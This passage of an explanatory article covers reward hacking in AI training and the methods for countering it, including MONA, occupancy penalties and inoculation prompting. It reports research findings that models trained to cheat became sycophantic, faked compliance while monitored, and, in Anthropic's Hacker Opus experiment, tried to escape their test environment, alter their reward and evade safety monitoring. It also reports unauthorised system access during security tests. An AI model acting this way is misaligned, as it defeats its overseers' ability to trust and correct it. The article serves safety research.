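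These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have to estimate r or use a held-out check. The occupancy measure is also hard to calculate, so the method trains an extra network to estimate how the agent's behaviour differs from the trusted policy's. The penalty becomes infinite if the agent enters a situation that the trusted policy never visits, so the agent can't discover a completely new strategy, even a good one.

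### Approving each step

Some gaming takes several steps, and the early steps lead to reward only later. *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, tries to prevent this. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA gives credit only for the action's immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later.

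In one of its test environments, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Passing the tests earns a reward, so the agent can gain by writing tests that are trivial to pass. Suppose the program passes careful tests 60 percent of the time and trivial ones every time. An overseer reads the tests before the agent writes the program, and scores careful tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.1.

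| First step | Credit in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Writes careful tests | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Writes trivial tests | 1.0 | 0.1 |

When an agent first writes tests and then writes code to pass them, ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the second step easier. Under MONA, success in the second step does not count towards the first, so the agent learns to write tests that the overseer approves of. It still earns the usual reward for passing them in the second step.

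Under MONA, a plan's success never adds to the reward for its first step, so an agent has no reason to learn a first step that only makes sense as part of a hidden plan to cheat. The overseer therefore does not have to detect the plan. But the agent can still game a single step, for example by writing tests that look careful but check very little. MONA is not designed to prevent this, because single-step gaming should be easier to address.

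The drawback of MONA is that the agent depends on the overseer's foresight. If an overseer had scored AlphaGo's moves in this way and disapproved of Move 37, the program would have learned not to play it, however many games the move won. MONA's tests used two-step tasks with language models and simple grid-based games, so they don't show how well overseers could judge hundreds of steps in a large software project.

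### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Rewarding a model for cheating can also change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker model only to game programming tasks and found that it also became 22.5 percent more sycophantic.

Researchers call the broader problem *emergent misalignment*. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

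In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking could have a similar effect. They told models about possible exploits, either in the prompt or through training on invented documents. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on programming tasks where cheating could earn a pass. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in separate tests, including conversations, tasks for agents and realistic coding sessions. According to Beigi and colleagues, the misconduct included appearing to comply when monitored while pursuing other goals when unobserved.

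MacDiarmid and colleagues later gave the affected models safety training, using human feedback on ordinary conversations. Misconduct then disappeared from conversation tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests of agents, so a developer who tested only conversations would have thought the training had worked.

### Telling the model that exploits are allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, then remove this statement when they test or release the model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced the wider misconduct by 75 to 90 percent. Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude.

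Permission to cheat can make a model behave better. When a model is rewarded for passing a task by editing the tests, the reward also reinforces disobedience if its instructions forbade the edit, but not if they allowed it. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission breaks this association.

Inoculation can also reduce the cheating itself when a model learns by imitating examples. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an experiment in which the training examples showed cheating on tests and the prompts asked for it. The resulting model did not learn to cheat. In reinforcement learning, however, the faulty reward remains, so the model can keep exploiting it throughout training.

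### Doubts about inoculation

Because MacDiarmid and colleagues told the models about exploits, their experiment can't show how often a model would discover exploits on its own and then misbehave more widely. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether the result applied elsewhere, because they lacked access to Anthropic's models and training tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce both versions of the experiment outside Anthropic. It found the effect only in part.

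Dubiński and colleagues raise a more serious doubt about inoculation. They found that inoculated models could pass standard tests but misbehave when a prompt resembled the one used in training. They call this *conditional misalignment*.

Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with thousands of ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those answers. The researchers then repeated the training with an inoculation, the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, this largely removed the behaviour in tests without the instruction. When the test included the instruction, the model called itself Hitler nearly 100 percent of the time.

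The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the behaviour back in many runs, despite meaning the opposite. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar prompts brought the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) may help explain such differences. It found that a prompt was more likely to restore the behaviour if it produced internal activity similar to the training prompt's, and that this similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than its wording did.

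Anthropic's method may be safer than these experiments suggest. Dubiński and colleagues mostly trained models on text from other sources, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, then asked it other questions with the original prompt. It gave misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time if the training examples came from another model, and 11.6 percent if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. With DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the examples reduced the rate from 6.3 to 3.1 percent.

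Neither change eliminated the problem, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. Cheating on tests may also be easier to inoculate against than adopting Hitler's character, because models probably associate cheating less strongly with evil. A developer who uses inoculation should still test the model with prompts like those it saw in training, including ones that forbid cheating.

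### Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up

Another way to limit the spread is to remove the tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' biased reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

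In February, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. In April, it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to review them. More than 10 percent had problems; for example, some allowed reward hacking, and others were broken or had incorrect settings.

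Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on 80 real training tasks that allowed or had already led to reward hacking, to see how the tasks would affect it. In simulations, this model tried to escape from its test environment, attack internal and outside systems, alter its own reward and evade safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as badly, which is good evidence that the training caused the change.

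This result partly answers the objection that MacDiarmid and colleagues used a prepared set-up, because the tasks came from Anthropic's real training. But Qi and colleagues chose those tasks because they were flawed. A normal training run would contain a much smaller share of such tasks, so the effect there could be much weaker.

The misconduct was also narrower than in earlier experiments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, was no worse than ordinary Claude on tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, but it would do such things if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

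This resembles conditional misalignment, with grading as the trigger. It also fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning can make a model unusually responsive to what it predicts its grader will reward. A safety test that looks like an ordinary conversation could miss the problem.

In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had decreased in its models over time and suggested that better training tasks had caused the decrease. It could not identify a single cause of the incidents, and its pre-release checks had not indicated misconduct this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking task with no permitted solution.

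### What each response needs

Nearly all of these changes require information that the training reward does not provide, such as a list of known tricks, a trusted policy or an overseer's judgement, so the choice between them depends partly on which of these the developer has.

| Response | What it needs | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Block the shortcut | A shortcut that a simple rule can recognise | Qwen's coding agents |
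| Penalise suspicious methods | Full records of each run and a regularly updated list of tricks | Qwen's coding agents, on three versions of SWE-bench |
| Judge work by using it | A browser and an AI judge for every output | Qwen's models for building web pages |
| Remove faulty tasks | A review of the training tasks | Qwen's coding tasks; Anthropic has also reviewed its own training tasks |
| Average several reward models | Reward models with different errors | Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, by Beigi and colleagues |
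| Adversarial auditing | Reliable examples of good answers and a model trained to find exploits | The same models |
| HARVE | Access to the reward model's weights and examples of each flaw | Fixed pairs of answers, with eight reward models |
| Early stopping | A held-out check during training | Implied by the curves of Gao and colleagues, which used a synthetic true reward |
| KL penalty | A good starting model | Chatbots, coding tasks and simulators |
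| χ² penalty on occupancy | A trusted policy and a way to set the penalty's strength | Three simulators, a grid-based game and a chatbot |
| MONA | An overseer who can judge each step in advance | Two-step language-model tasks and grid-based games |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted behaviour, and later tests with similar prompts | Anthropic's reinforcement learning and smaller experiments by Dubiński and colleagues |
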